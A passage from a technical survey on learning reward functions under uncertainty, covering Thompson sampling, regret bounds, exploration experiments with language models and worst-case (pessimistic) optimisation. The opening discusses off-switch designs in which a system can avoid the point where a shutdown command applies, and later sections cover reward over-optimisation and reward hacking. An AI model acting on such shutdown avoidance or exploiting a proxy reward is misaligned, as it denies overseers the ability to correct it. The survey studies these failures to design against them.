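A shutdown command that the system had to obey, built in separately from its reward function, did better. The person could then earn 0.9 on average by ordering the safe action and shutting down any system that disobeyed. But this too failed when the system could avoid reaching the point where the command applied. Carey also tried rewarding the system for shutting down. A large reward made systems that were working properly shut down needlessly. A reward equal to what the system would otherwise have earned worked only if avoiding the switch reduced the system's reward, even slightly.

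Carey concludes that safety should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, not on an entire prior and reward function being right. In a related approach, Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the system separate utility functions for deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing its task, weighted so that earlier ones always take priority. Nayebi proves that such a system defers in a version of the off-switch game where it cannot observe everything. The system keeps deferring as it learns, because the deference does not come from uncertainty. Designers still have to specify deference correctly, but that is probably easier than specifying everything a person might want.

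The critics are right about the most important case, in which a system has learned the wrong thing with confidence. That is when people most need an off switch, and the theorem's assumptions do not hold there. The inequality is still correct, and it gives a good reason to build systems that represent their uncertainty accurately, especially while they have much to learn.

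## Thompson sampling: acting on one sampled reward function

A system can find out which reward function is true by asking a direct question or by learning from feedback on its actions. In the second case, its actions determine what it learns, and it can stop learning too early if it always acts on the average reward.

Suppose the person in the running example has already chosen C over B once. With α = 1, the probabilities of R1, R2 and R3 are 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90, and A has the highest average reward. But A is worth 4 under all three candidates, so a rating of A gives no information about which one is true. A system that maximises average reward and only receives ratings of its own responses will keep giving A, even if R1 is true and B is worth 10.

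Thompson sampling, which William Thompson described in 1933, avoids this trap by adding randomness in proportion to the system's uncertainty. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw one reward function at random from the posterior.
2. Give the response that is best under that function, as if it were true.
3. Observe the person's feedback.
4. Update the posterior with Bayes' rule and start again.

The chance of giving a response therefore equals the current probability that it is the best one. After the choice of C over B, the system gives A in 90% of rounds, D in 6% and B in 4%. Each candidate assigns a different value to B, and likewise to D, so one accurate rating of either reveals which candidate is true. The system takes about ten rounds on average to give one of them.

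### The price of learning

With the original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, Thompson sampling gives B half the time, D 30% of the time and A 20% of the time. Its average reward is 0.5 × 5.8 + 0.3 × 3.3 + 0.2 × 4.0 = 4.69, which is 1.11 less than the 5.8 from always giving B. Thompson sampling gives up this reward in order to learn. The loss is large for a single round, since picking one of the four responses at random would average 4.5.

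The system never gives C, although C has the second-highest average and does fairly well under every candidate. This is because C isn't the best option under any single candidate, and Thompson sampling always picks the best option under the one it has sampled.

Researchers measure the cost of learning by regret, which is the reward lost over T rounds compared with giving the best response every time:

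Regret(T) = Σ [R(y*) − R(y_t)],

where R is the true reward function, y* is the best response under it, and y_t is the response in round t. Bayesian regret averages this over the system's beliefs about R. In the trap described above, always giving A loses 0.56 per round on average, for ever. Thompson sampling loses about 1.0 in the first round, but its total regret never exceeds about 10 on average, because it stops making mistakes once it has tried B or D. The system that always gives A has lost more than that after 18 rounds.

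Regret that grows in proportion to T means the system keeps making the same mistakes. If regret grows like the square root of T, a run 100 times as long has ten times the total regret, so the average regret per round falls to a tenth.

### Choosing two responses to compare

Most human feedback on language models consists of comparisons, so the system has to choose two responses. Double Thompson sampling draws a reward function and takes its best response, then draws further reward functions until one of them has a different best response. If p_i is the probability that response i is best, the chance of comparing i with j is

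p_i · p_j · [1/(1 − p_i) + 1/(1 − p_j)].

For B and D this is 0.15 × (2 + 1.43) = 0.51. For A and B it is 0.33, and for A and D it is 0.16. If the person compares B with D and prefers B, the probability of R1 rises to 86% and R3 is practically ruled out. If they prefer D, R1 is practically ruled out, and R2 and R3 become almost equally likely.

Another rule, infomax, picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain because data is lacking. This is the pair whose choice probabilities have the highest variance across the candidates. The table compares the two rules in the running example with α = 1, and its last column gives the value of information for each comparison.

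| Pair | Chance under double Thompson sampling | Variance of the choice probability | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | 0.51 | 0.184 | 2.4 |
| A and B | 0.33 | 0.157 | 2.4 |
| A and D | 0.16 | 0.180 | 0.8 |
| C and D | 0 | 0.201 | 1.9 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.151 | 2.3 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.084 | 1.4 |

Infomax would compare C with D. If the person then preferred C, there would still be a 10% chance that R3 is true and B is worth −8. Comparing B with D checks this more reliably because it tests B directly. Double Thompson sampling sometimes wastes a comparison on A and D, but its comparisons are worth 2.1 on average, slightly more than infomax's 1.9. It concentrates on responses that might be the best, while infomax also compares responses that certainly aren't.

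### What the regret guarantees assume

In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) proved what they believed was the first regret guarantee for reinforcement learning from preferences. Their algorithm keeps a posterior over both the rewards and how actions lead from one state to another. In each round it draws two complete models of the task from this posterior, plans the best policy for each, and runs both policies. A person then picks the better of the two resulting trajectories (sequences of states and actions). One choice between long trajectories gives little information about any single step, so the algorithm assigns credit to individual steps with a Bayesian linear regression on the difference in how often the two trajectories visited each state-action pair.

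Both trajectories count towards the regret, which is the sum of 2V* − V(π₁) − V(π₂) over the rounds. Here V is a policy's expected total reward and V* is the highest possible value. The proof adapts an argument by Russo and Van Roy that compares what a round costs with what it teaches. Define the information ratio as

Γ = (expected regret in the round)² / (information gained about which policy is best).

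If Γ has an upper limit, a round can have high regret only if it is also informative. The system can learn no more in total than the entropy H of its initial belief about the best policy, which is 1.49 bits in the running example. The total regret over N rounds is therefore at most √(Γ·H·N). For dueling posterior sampling with S states, A actions and T steps, the regret eventually grows no faster than S·√(2AT·log A), with high probability.

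This result assumes, among other things, that a trajectory's value is the sum of the values of its steps, and that the probability of preferring one trajectory rises linearly with the difference in value, unlike the S-shaped Bradley–Terry curve. The guarantee also holds only in the long run, with no bound for a particular number of rounds. In simulations, some with Bradley–Terry choices, the method performed nearly as well as an algorithm that had access to the numerical rewards. In one task, where a small reward is easy to find and a larger one is hard to reach, it usually did better with slightly noisy preferences than with nearly noiseless ones. Novoseller and colleagues explain that the least noisy preferences made it harder to escape the easy but inferior policy.

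*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) extends the theory beyond small tables of states. Its algorithm draws a Q-function from the posterior, follows the policy that is best under it, and compares the resulting trajectory with one from the previous round's policy, so each round needs only one new draw. The regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, multiplied by terms for the trajectory length and the complexity of the function class.

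The theorem assumes that the class contains the true function and that the system can sample exactly from the posterior and find the best policy for any function it draws. The proof also requires the class to contain every average over functions that the posterior might produce. Since T comparisons can come out in 2^T ways, adding these averages can make even a finite class so complex that the bound grows in proportion to T and no longer provides a useful guarantee. Feng and Fu show that linear models avoid this problem, but leave open which other classes do. Exact posterior sampling is infeasible for large neural networks, so the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

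### A tenfold saving in comparisons

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested these rules in 2024 on Gemini Nano, a small language model. For each prompt, the model wrote 100 candidate responses, and the system selected two for a rater to compare. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the rater, choosing between responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities. The system updated its own reward model after every 32 comparisons but never changed Gemini Nano. To measure progress, the system picked the highest-scoring of 100 responses to each new prompt, and the rater compared it with a single ordinary response.

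Four ways of selecting the pair competed:

- Passive exploration took two responses at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favoured responses with high scores from a single reward model, ignoring uncertainty.
- Infomax used a ten-member ensemble to find the pair with the most uncertain outcome.
- Double Thompson sampling drew two members of such an ensemble and took the favourite response of each. If the favourites kept coinciding for 30 draws, it took the second response at random.

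With about 3,000 comparisons, double Thompson sampling matched what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. Boltzmann exploration was the best method without uncertainty estimates, but it needed far more comparisons than double Thompson sampling. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that this is because infomax seeks information whether or not it helps to find the best response, as the small example illustrates. Ensembles with more than ten members brought little further improvement.

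They also followed a single prompt to see how uncertainty helped. The rater preferred one of two responses 57.5% of the time. Boltzmann exploration came to favour the other response and never corrected the error. The ensemble's average prediction was also wrong at times, but its uncertainty range still included the right answer, so double Thompson sampling kept testing and eventually corrected the prediction.

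### Efficient exploration at a larger scale

Asghari and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, reported a larger experiment in March 2026 with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their system processes prompts in batches of 64. The current policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, and the system selects the pair whose choice probability varies most across its 100 ensemble members. A simulated rater based on Gemini 1.5 Pro then picks the better response, and the system updates both the reward model and the policy before the next batch.

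One prompt asked for a remark about water intake to be classified as positive or negative, without reasons. Under this selection rule, the least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

The system matched ordinary offline training on 200,000 comparisons while using fewer than 20,000. Offline training collects all its comparisons from the initial model, fits a reward model to them, and only then trains the policy, so the tenfold reduction comes from several changes combined. Updating the policy as comparisons arrived did much better than offline training even with randomly chosen pairs, and choosing pairs by uncertainty improved the results further. Online training tended to collapse after a while, so Asghari and colleagues also added a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal, which prevented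 the collapse.

The paper measured a tenfold reduction in the number of comparisons needed, but its prediction of a thousandfold reduction, from a billion comparisons to a million, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's win rate against the initial model and extended both curves far beyond the data. A billion comparisons is 5,000 times the size of the largest offline run. The curves imply that the number of offline comparisons needed grows roughly as the 2.2 power of the number that the efficient system uses. If the true power were 2.0, the predicted reduction would be only about 500-fold.

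### Why the losing rule did well the second time

The 2026 system uses infomax as its selection rule, although infomax had performed worse than double Thompson sampling two years earlier. The results do not contradict each other, because Asghari and colleagues did not test double Thompson sampling. The two set-ups also differed in ways that probably made infomax more useful in the 2026 one.

In the first experiment, the 100 candidates always came from the same unimproved model, so many of them were poor, and infomax could use comparisons to find out exactly how poor they were. In the second, the 16 candidates came from a policy that improved after every batch. The improving policy shifted the comparisons towards good responses, as double Thompson sampling does by choosing likely winners.

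The systems also used their reward models for different purposes. The 2024 system only had to identify the best of 100 responses. The 2026 system trained its policy on pairs of highest- and lowest-scoring responses, so identifying bad responses was useful too. It also had ten times as many ensemble members and trained the underlying language model instead of leaving it frozen. Comparing the two rules directly in the newer set-up would show how much each of these differences matters.

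Both experiments used simulated raters whose choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, the same formula built into the learning systems. Choosing comparisons carefully does not correct errors in that model of human choice, so the saving with human raters could be quite different from tenfold.

### Ensembles of policies

All these systems train a reward model and then use it to choose responses or train a policy. The separate reward model can be skipped because every policy implies a reward function. The dropout method in *RewardUQ* recovered that function by rearranging the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. An ensemble of policies is therefore also an ensemble of reward functions, and picking one policy at random and following it amounts to Thompson sampling with a KL penalty. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (Xu, Dong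 and colleagues, 2023) had combined a similar idea with Thompson sampling in deliberately simple examples.

*POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) scales Thompson sampling to models with billions of parameters. The method trains each policy so that the differences between its implied rewards match the differences between observed rewards. The unknown constant in each implied reward, β · log Z, is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels. For a single policy, this training is equivalent, up to scaling, to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses.

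To keep the policies different, POETS gives each policy its own random whole-number weight for every new result. The weight is zero 37% of the time, one 37% of the time, and higher otherwise. The policies share almost the whole network and differ only in small LoRA adapters on the output layer. For a model with 8 billion parameters, running 16 policies took 7.7% more time and 16.8% more memory than running one.

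In searches for stable proteins, drug-like molecules and quantum circuits, POETS found good candidates in fewer trials than most alternatives. In an experiment closer to the problem of over-optimisation, Menet and colleagues trained a model on programming problems with about three public tests each, then checked its programs against about 37 hidden tests. GRPO with a similar fast-learning output layer overfitted the public tests, while improvements from POETS carried over to the hidden ones.

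The rewards in these tasks came from test suites, formulas and scoring models, so POETS has shown that an ensemble of policies can explore well when a numerical reward is available. Learning from human comparisons has not yet been tested. Menet and colleagues prove that exact Thompson sampling with a KL penalty has low regret under a Gaussian prior. They state that this proof does not cover POETS itself, because the ensemble introduces an error of unknown size.

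### The case for greedy methods

Deliberate exploration may be less necessary than the trap at the start of this section suggests. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, studied a system that fits one reward function to all its comparisons, without estimating uncertainty, and follows the best policy for that function under a KL penalty. They proved that the system's regret grows only like log T, slower than √T.

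This works because the penalty already makes the policy explore. Wu and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The best policy then multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β). Every response that the reference policy can produce therefore keeps a positive probability, so feedback on all of them keeps arriving.

The KL penalty also frees the system from the trap. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives all four responses equally often, a system acting on the average reward gives A 60% of the time and D 29% of the time, so it soon receives a rating of D and learns which candidate is true. But with β = 0.1, it gives D only about once in 1,600 rounds.

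The theorem reflects this, since its regret bound contains the factor exp(1/β), which grows so quickly as β falls that the guarantee is weak when the penalty is light. Regret is also measured more leniently here, against the best policy under the same penalty. If the reference policy almost never produces a brilliant response, failing to find that response adds little regret. In simulations with six possible actions and β = 1, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than methods that give uncertain options a bonus.

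*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) reaches a stronger conclusion using a less demanding measure of regret. This measure counts only the loss from the response that the learned reward function ranks highest, and ignores the randomised responses that the system gives while collecting feedback. Measured this way, the total regret of a greedy system stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. When the comparisons are instead collected in advance from the reference policy, the expected loss falls exponentially as their number grows.

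These results hold under three conditions. The true reward function must be among the candidates. The candidates must form a compact set, which roughly means that a finite number of them can approximate all the others. And under every candidate, the best response must beat all others by at least a fixed margin. Once the errors in the learned rewards are smaller than half this margin, the learned rewards rank the best response first and the loss is exactly zero.

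The margin condition is the least realistic one for language models, because a good response usually has paraphrases that are almost as good. Kang replies that people may be unable to distinguish responses whose rewards differ very slightly. Confusing two such responses also does little harm, though the proof no longer applies. In Kang's own simulation, with six actions and a true margin of at least 0.27, the total regret levelled off after about 100 rounds. The fitted class still contained a reward function that rated all actions equally, so the margin condition held for the true reward function but not for every candidate.

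These results are consistent with the tenfold saving. The theorems describe how regret grows in the long run, while the experiments count the comparisons needed to reach a given level of performance. Two methods can both have logarithmic regret even if one needs ten times as much data. Boltzmann exploration, like greedy sampling, draws responses with probabilities that rise exponentially with a single estimated reward. It improved in the 2024 experiment, but much more slowly than double Thompson sampling. So greedy methods are a reasonable default when the KL penalty is substantial and comparisons are easy to collect, and uncertainty estimates are most useful when human judgements are the main constraint.

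### Collecting data and serving users

Thompson sampling gives up immediate reward for information that will improve later decisions. This is usually worthwhile during data collection, because a bad response does little harm when a rater sees it and marks it as worse, and what the system learns can improve its answers to millions of users.

After deployment, the same randomness often lowers the average reward without any benefit. If nobody uses the feedback, the system in the running example averages 1.11 less reward per response than if it always gave B. It produces the disastrous −8 in 10% of cases instead of 20%, but only because it gives B half as often. With many uncertain options, Thompson sampling does much worse.

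Suppose one response has an average reward of 2 and almost no uncertainty. Another 100 responses each have an average reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, with independent errors. In a randomly drawn reward function, the highest of those 100 rewards is about 7.5, so the system almost always picks one of the uncertain responses. That response is worth 0 on average, because its high reward came from the random draw. A single draw contains the errors that averaging would cancel, and optimising it strongly selects for those errors, as with any over-optimised reward model.

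The same behaviour makes sense for data collection. If the posterior is accurate, one of the 100 responses is probably worth about 7.5, and the system can find it by testing them. It loses 2 per round during the search and gains about 5.5 per round afterwards.

Mistakes made during learning can cause harm. A robot can break something while trying out a policy, and a medical trial exposes patients to the treatments it compares. Novoseller and colleagues had such applications in mind, which is why their regret counts the losses from both trajectories. When paid raters judge written text, the quality of the final model matters far more than the regret during learning.

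A system can also use different rules for the two stages. While collecting comparisons, Asghari and colleagues had their policy choose each token randomly from the five most probable, which made the responses more varied. When they measured final performance, the policy always took the most probable token.

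## Optimising for the worst plausible reward function

In the running example, a system that maximises average reward gives B, although there is a 20% chance that B is worth −8. A more cautious system finds the lowest reward each response could get under any reward function that the evidence leaves open, and picks the response whose lowest reward is highest. The lowest rewards of A, B, C and D are 4, −8, 2 and 0, so this system gives A. The person then gets 4 whichever candidate is true. Choosing between responses at random cannot guarantee more, because no response is worth more than 4 under R3.

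This caution lowers the average reward by 1.8. Worst-case optimisation also takes no account of how probable each candidate is. If the probability of R3 fell to 0.1%, the average reward of B would rise to 9.2, but the system would still give A as long as it counted R3 as plausible. The choice therefore depends heavily on which reward functions the system counts as plausible.

### Building the plausible set

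If there are only a few candidate reward functions, the system can rank them by posterior probability and keep the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen confidence level. At 80%, R1 and R2 are enough, and the best choice is B, which earns at least 8 under both. At 95%, the set also includes R3, and the best choice changes to A.

An ensemble can also serve as a plausible set, but the confidence level then depends on the number of members, K. If the members and the true reward function were independent draws from the same posterior, a response's true reward would fall below all K scores with probability 1/(K + 1), or one in six for five members. With normally distributed scores, the lowest of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 20 is 1.9 below. Adding members therefore makes the system more cautious even if the posterior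 stays the same.

For a linear head, the natural set is an ellipsoid around the most probable weights θ̂:

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂) ≤ b².

Here H is the curvature matrix from the Laplace approximation, and b sets the size. The ellipsoid is long in directions that few comparisons have tested. For a response with embedding z, the lowest reward in the set is

θ̂·z − b · √(zᵀH⁻¹z) = r(y) − b · u(y).

Any plausible θ can be written as θ̂ + δ, where √(δᵀHδ) is at most b. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, δ·z is at least −√(δᵀHδ) · √(zᵀH⁻¹z), and therefore at least −b · √(zᵀH⁻¹z). It attains this bound when δ = −b · H⁻¹z/u(y), so the worst-case score is the ordinary score minus b standard deviations.

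The right value of b depends on what the set has to cover. If the posterior is Gaussian, an ellipsoid that contains the true weights with 95% probability needs b ≈ 2.4 for a head with two weights and b ≈ 24 for one with 512. A 95% lower bound on the reward of a single response, fixed in advance, needs only b ≈ 1.6. The ellipsoid covers every response that optimisation might find, but with 512 weights this means subtracting 24 standard deviations, which would rule out almost anything new. Developers can instead tune b by trial and error, but the set then no longer has a stated confidence level.

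### A game against an adversary

Write J(π, R) for the average reward of policy π under R, and S for the plausible set. The system solves

max over π of min over R in S of J(π, R).

Worst-case optimisation is a game in which the system picks a policy and an imaginary adversary then picks the reward function in S that gives this policy its lowest score.

The basic guarantee takes one line to prove. Let π̂ be the system's choice and R* the true reward function. If R* is in S, then

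J(π̂, R*) ≥ min over R in S of J(π̂, R),

because a minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any member. If S contains R* with 95% probability, the guarantee holds with 95% probability.

A second result explains why this approach suits learning from limited data. By definition, the worst case of π̂ is at least as good as that of any other policy π. Hence

J(π, R*) − J(π̂, R*) ≤ J(π, R*) − min over R in S of J(π, R).

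The right side measures how far the plausible functions can undervalue π. If the data determine the value of one good policy fairly precisely, π̂ will be nearly as good as that policy, even if the values of all the others are very uncertain. A system that optimises a single estimate lacks this protection, because overestimating the value of any one policy can lead it to choose the wrong one.

Syed and Schapire (2007) used such a game for apprenticeship learning, where a system learns from an expert's demonstrations. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown non-negative weights that add up to one. The system maximises its lead over the expert, while the adversary minimises that lead by putting all the weight on the feature where it is smallest. If the expert averages 3 on one feature and 5 on another, a policy that averages 4 and 7 is better by at least 1 whatever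 the weights are. Copying the expert guarantees a lead of 0, so the solution is never worse than the expert, provided the demonstrations show the expert's averages accurately.

Optimising for the worst case can still produce poor behaviour in practice. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) tested LPAL, a later max-min method by Syed and colleagues, on a small grid of white and red cells with unknown costs. The single demonstration crossed only white cells to reach the exit. LPAL's policy always avoided red cells, but it also had to match the demonstrator's feature totals exactly, so it moved quite randomly and did not always reach the exit quickly. Brown and colleagues argue that planning for the worst case alone can make systems so cautious that, for example, a self-driving car would never merge onto a busy motorway.

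### When a constant changes the choice

Comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward function, but the worst case depends on that level. For example, adding 12 to every value of R3 changes no preference or predicted choice.

| Response | R1 | R2 | R3 + 12 | Lowest reward before | Lowest reward after | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 4 | −8 | 4 | 12 |
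| C | 6 | 5 | 14 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 9 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The best single response is now C, which guarantees a reward of 5. Mixing B and C in the ratio 9 to 4 raises the guarantee to about 7.1, and the best mixture, with 65% B, 18% C and 17% D, guarantees 7.6. A meaningless change has moved the system from always giving A to mostly giving B, by far the worst response under R3. This happens because the adversary picks the reward function that gives the lowest expected reward, not the one under which the choice is worst, and after the shift R3 gives every response a fairly high reward. The same shift does not change which response averaging picks.

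One fix is to score each response relative to a reference response, using R(y) − R(y_ref). Any constant added to a reward function then cancels, and the worst-case score is the improvement over the reference guaranteed under every plausible function. The reference scores 0 under all of them, so the system never has to choose a response with a negative worst-case score.

The result then depends heavily on the choice of reference. If the reference is any single response in the example, no other response or mixture beats it under all three candidates, so the system keeps it, even if it is B. If the reference is a policy that gives all four responses equally often, the best mixture is 54% C, 27% D and 19% B, which guarantees an improvement of only 0.14.

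The grid experiment of Brown and colleagues also shows that the policy depends on the baseline against which rewards are measured. Their method optimises the average over the worst 5% of sampled reward functions, which is less pessimistic than optimising for the single worst. With absolute rewards, its policy took a short cut through a red cell, because white cells might be penalised too. With rewards measured relative to the demonstrator, who had visited only white cells, the policy avoided red cells.

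Another fix is minimax regret, which Regan and Boutilier (2009) applied to Markov decision processes with uncertain rewards. A policy's regret under a reward function is how far it falls short of the best policy for that function. The system chooses the policy whose largest regret over the plausible set is smallest. Since the same function scores both policies, any constant added to its scores cancels here as well.

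In the example, minimax regret picks C, whose largest regret is 4. Thompson sampling never picks C, even though C is always close to the best response. Randomising, mostly between C and B, lowers the largest average regret only to 3.5.

Minimax regret also has weaknesses. Like averaging, it depends on the units of the candidate reward functions, and it also depends on which options are available. Suppose we add a response E worth 20 under R1 and −20 under R2 and R3. E has a regret of 29 under R2, so the system would not choose it. But E raises the regret of C under R1 to 14, so the system switches from C to B, whose largest regret is still 12. The rule also takes a lot of computation for large models, because it requires finding the best policy for every plausible reward function.

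### One worst case per response or per policy

A system that chooses randomly between responses can take the minimum over reward functions either for each response separately or for the policy as a whole. Suppose it gives C and D half the time each, with the original rewards. The lowest reward for C is 2, under R3, and the lowest for D is 0, under R1. Averaging these minima gives 1, but this combines rewards from R1 and R3, which cannot both be true. The policy's average reward is 3 under R1, 7 under R2 and 2.5 under R3, so the worst case for the policy as a whole is 2.5.

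The per-policy minimum is never lower than the average of the per-response minima, because under any single reward function each response earns at least its own minimum. The two are equal if the plausible set contains every combination of individually plausible rewards, a property known in robust optimisation as rectangularity. In the example, a rectangular set would include a function that assigns rewards of 4, −8, 2 and 0 to A, B, C and D, but none of the three candidates does this.

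The same difference appears with an ellipsoid. The linear head in the earlier example gave one response a reward of 1.99 (standard deviation 0.44) and another a reward of 2.02 (standard deviation 2.9). With b = 2, their lower bounds are 1.1 and −3.7, which average −1.3. The per-policy bound for an even mixture is higher, at −0.9, because the standard deviation for the averaged embedding is less than the average of the two standard deviations.

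Methods that take the lowest ensemble score for each response, or subtract b · u(y) from each score, use the per-response minimum. This is easy to compute because each response gets one pessimistic score, and the policy can be trained on those scores in the ordinary way. Syed and Schapire's game and the methods described below use the per-policy minimum. The per-policy minimum is a better match when there is a single unknown reward function, but it only guarantees the policy's average reward. Under R1, a person who receives D still gets nothing.

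### Pessimistic estimates from comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, applied this reasoning to a linear reward learned from n comparisons. They proved that an ellipsoid around the most probable weights contains the true weights with probability 1 − δ, if its size shrinks like √((d + log(1/δ))/n), where d is the number of weights. They estimate a policy's value pessimistically, as the lowest value it has for any weights in this ellipsoid, and choose the policy with the highest estimate.

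The resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most the size of the ellipsoid multiplied by a coverage factor, which measures how well the comparisons cover the features of the best policy. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this bound if coverage stays the same. The bound does not depend on how well the comparisons cover bad policies, so the data need not include every way a response can go wrong.

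Features that both responses share can make these bounds far too wide, as they did with the Laplace approximation. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a reference vector from all features, and suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

They also proved that the ordinary estimate can fail where the pessimistic one succeeds. In one problem with four actions, a system that optimises the most probable reward function loses at least 0.1 on average for every n above 1, while the pessimistic system's loss shrinks like 1/√n.

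More data can fail to correct an error in the learned reward function. Suppose a dataset contains thousands of comparisons among good responses but only one with a bad response X, which is worth 1 point less than its rival. Under Bradley–Terry, X wins that comparison 27% of the time. If it does, the most probable reward function puts X far above its rival, and a system that maximises this function may well choose X. Further comparisons among the good responses do not correct this. A pessimistic system avoids X because it subtracts a large amount from X's estimated reward to account for uncertainty.

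Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the pessimistic estimate by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same coverage. But the calculation does not apply directly to a neural network whose features also change in training. They suggest that penalties for leaving the reference policy have a similar effect, because they keep the policy where data exist. Such penalties are a crude substitute, since a KL penalty penalises a well-tested change as much as an untested one.

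### Adversarial training of a language model

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, brought the ellipsoid to language models by letting the adversary change only the last layer of the reward model. Their method, AdvPO, also subtracts the reward of reference responses, such as good answers written by people. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses. Solving for the adversary's best move turns the game into ordinary maximisation of

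E[r(y)] − E[r(y_ref)] − b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g) − β · KL(π‖π₀).

The matrix M is the sum of the outer products of all the embeddings in the training comparisons. It can understate the uncertainty about features that the two responses in a comparison usually share, because it reflects how often a feature appeared rather than how often it differed between the responses.

The reference responses are meant to limit over-caution. The penalty vanishes when the policy's average embedding equals theirs, so the policy can move towards them even if they are unlike most of the data. Zhang and colleagues also proved that AdvPO is less pessimistic than subtracting each response's uncertainty separately, and the mixture of C and D illustrates why.

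In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy, ordinary reinforcement learning over-optimised the proxy, while AdvPO stayed close to the reference policy and kept the gold reward high. Zhang and colleagues then trained on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human judges compare the resulting models in pairs. The table gives the percentages of AdvPO's wins, ties and losses.

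| AdvPO against | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| The same with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Uncertainty subtracted per response | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

On summaries, much of AdvPO's gain seems to come from the reference responses. AdvPO beat ordinary training by 57 points, but by only 16 when ordinary training also used the references. Subtracting a fixed reference reward from a single estimate does not change which policy is best, so the references probably helped by making training steadier. The worst-case term still appears to help, since AdvPO led ordinary training with references by 10 and 16 points. The comparison with per-response penalties is less informative because the system using those penalties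 had no reference responses.

### A supervised loss as an adversary

The adversary does not need a set with a sharp boundary. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, let it pick any reward function in a broad class, but charge it for fitting the recorded choices badly. For a given policy π, the adversary minimises

η · (E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀)) + L(r),

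where L(r) is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and E_base averages over a baseline, such as the responses that people preferred. Subtracting the baseline cancels constants. The number η plays the part of set size. When it is close to zero, the adversary picks the function that fits the data best, and as it grows, the adversary accepts a worse fit in order to lower the policy's score.

Solving this directly would require a new adversary after every change to the policy. Liu and colleagues reduced it to a single training loss in three steps:

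1. Let the adversary move first. This gives the same solution if the class of reward functions is convex, as linear ones are, and meets a few technical conditions.
2. For a fixed r, the best policy π_r is the usual exponential reweighting of π₀, and its reward minus the KL penalty is β log Z.
3. Write the reward in terms of that policy, as r(y) = β log(π_r(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, and substitute it. The log Z terms cancel.

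Apart from a constant, this leaves

L(β log(π_r/π₀)) + ηβ · E_base[−log π_r(y)].

The first term is the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss of Rafailov and colleagues. The second is an ordinary supervised loss that makes the baseline responses more likely. Other developers had already added such a term to preference training, and Liu and colleagues showed that it acts as a worst-case penalty.

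The paper's smallest example has three responses with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, which the reference policy gives with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The only data point is a preference for the first response over the second. The DPO loss is lowest when the second response has probability zero, however the probability is split between the first and third. An even split therefore minimises the loss, but it lowers the average reward from 0.675 to 0.5. The supervised term removes this freedom by raising the probability of the first response to 1.

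Liu and colleagues also proved that the policy's shortfall against any policy that the data cover shrinks at a rate of 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The bound contains the factor (1 + exp(R))², where R is the range of possible rewards. This factor is about 3,100 for a range of 4, so the bound is more informative about how the shortfall shrinks with more data than about its size. In tests on two 7-billion-parameter chat models, the combined loss outperformed DPO alone. However, its caution depends on the baseline, so if the preferred responses in the data are mediocre, a large η keeps the policy close to mediocre answers.

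### Rewards correlated with the proxy

The plausible set can also come from a judgement about the proxy's quality. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, considered every reward function that has a given correlation ρ with the proxy, measured over the behaviour of the reference policy. Scale both rewards so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1 under that policy. The true reward then equals ρ times the proxy plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary chooses the remainder, and makes it low wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference policy did. The worst case is

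ρ · E_π[P] − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − E_π[P]²),

where P is the proxy. If the new policy does something L times as often as the reference policy, χ² is the average of (L − 1)² over the reference policy's behaviour.

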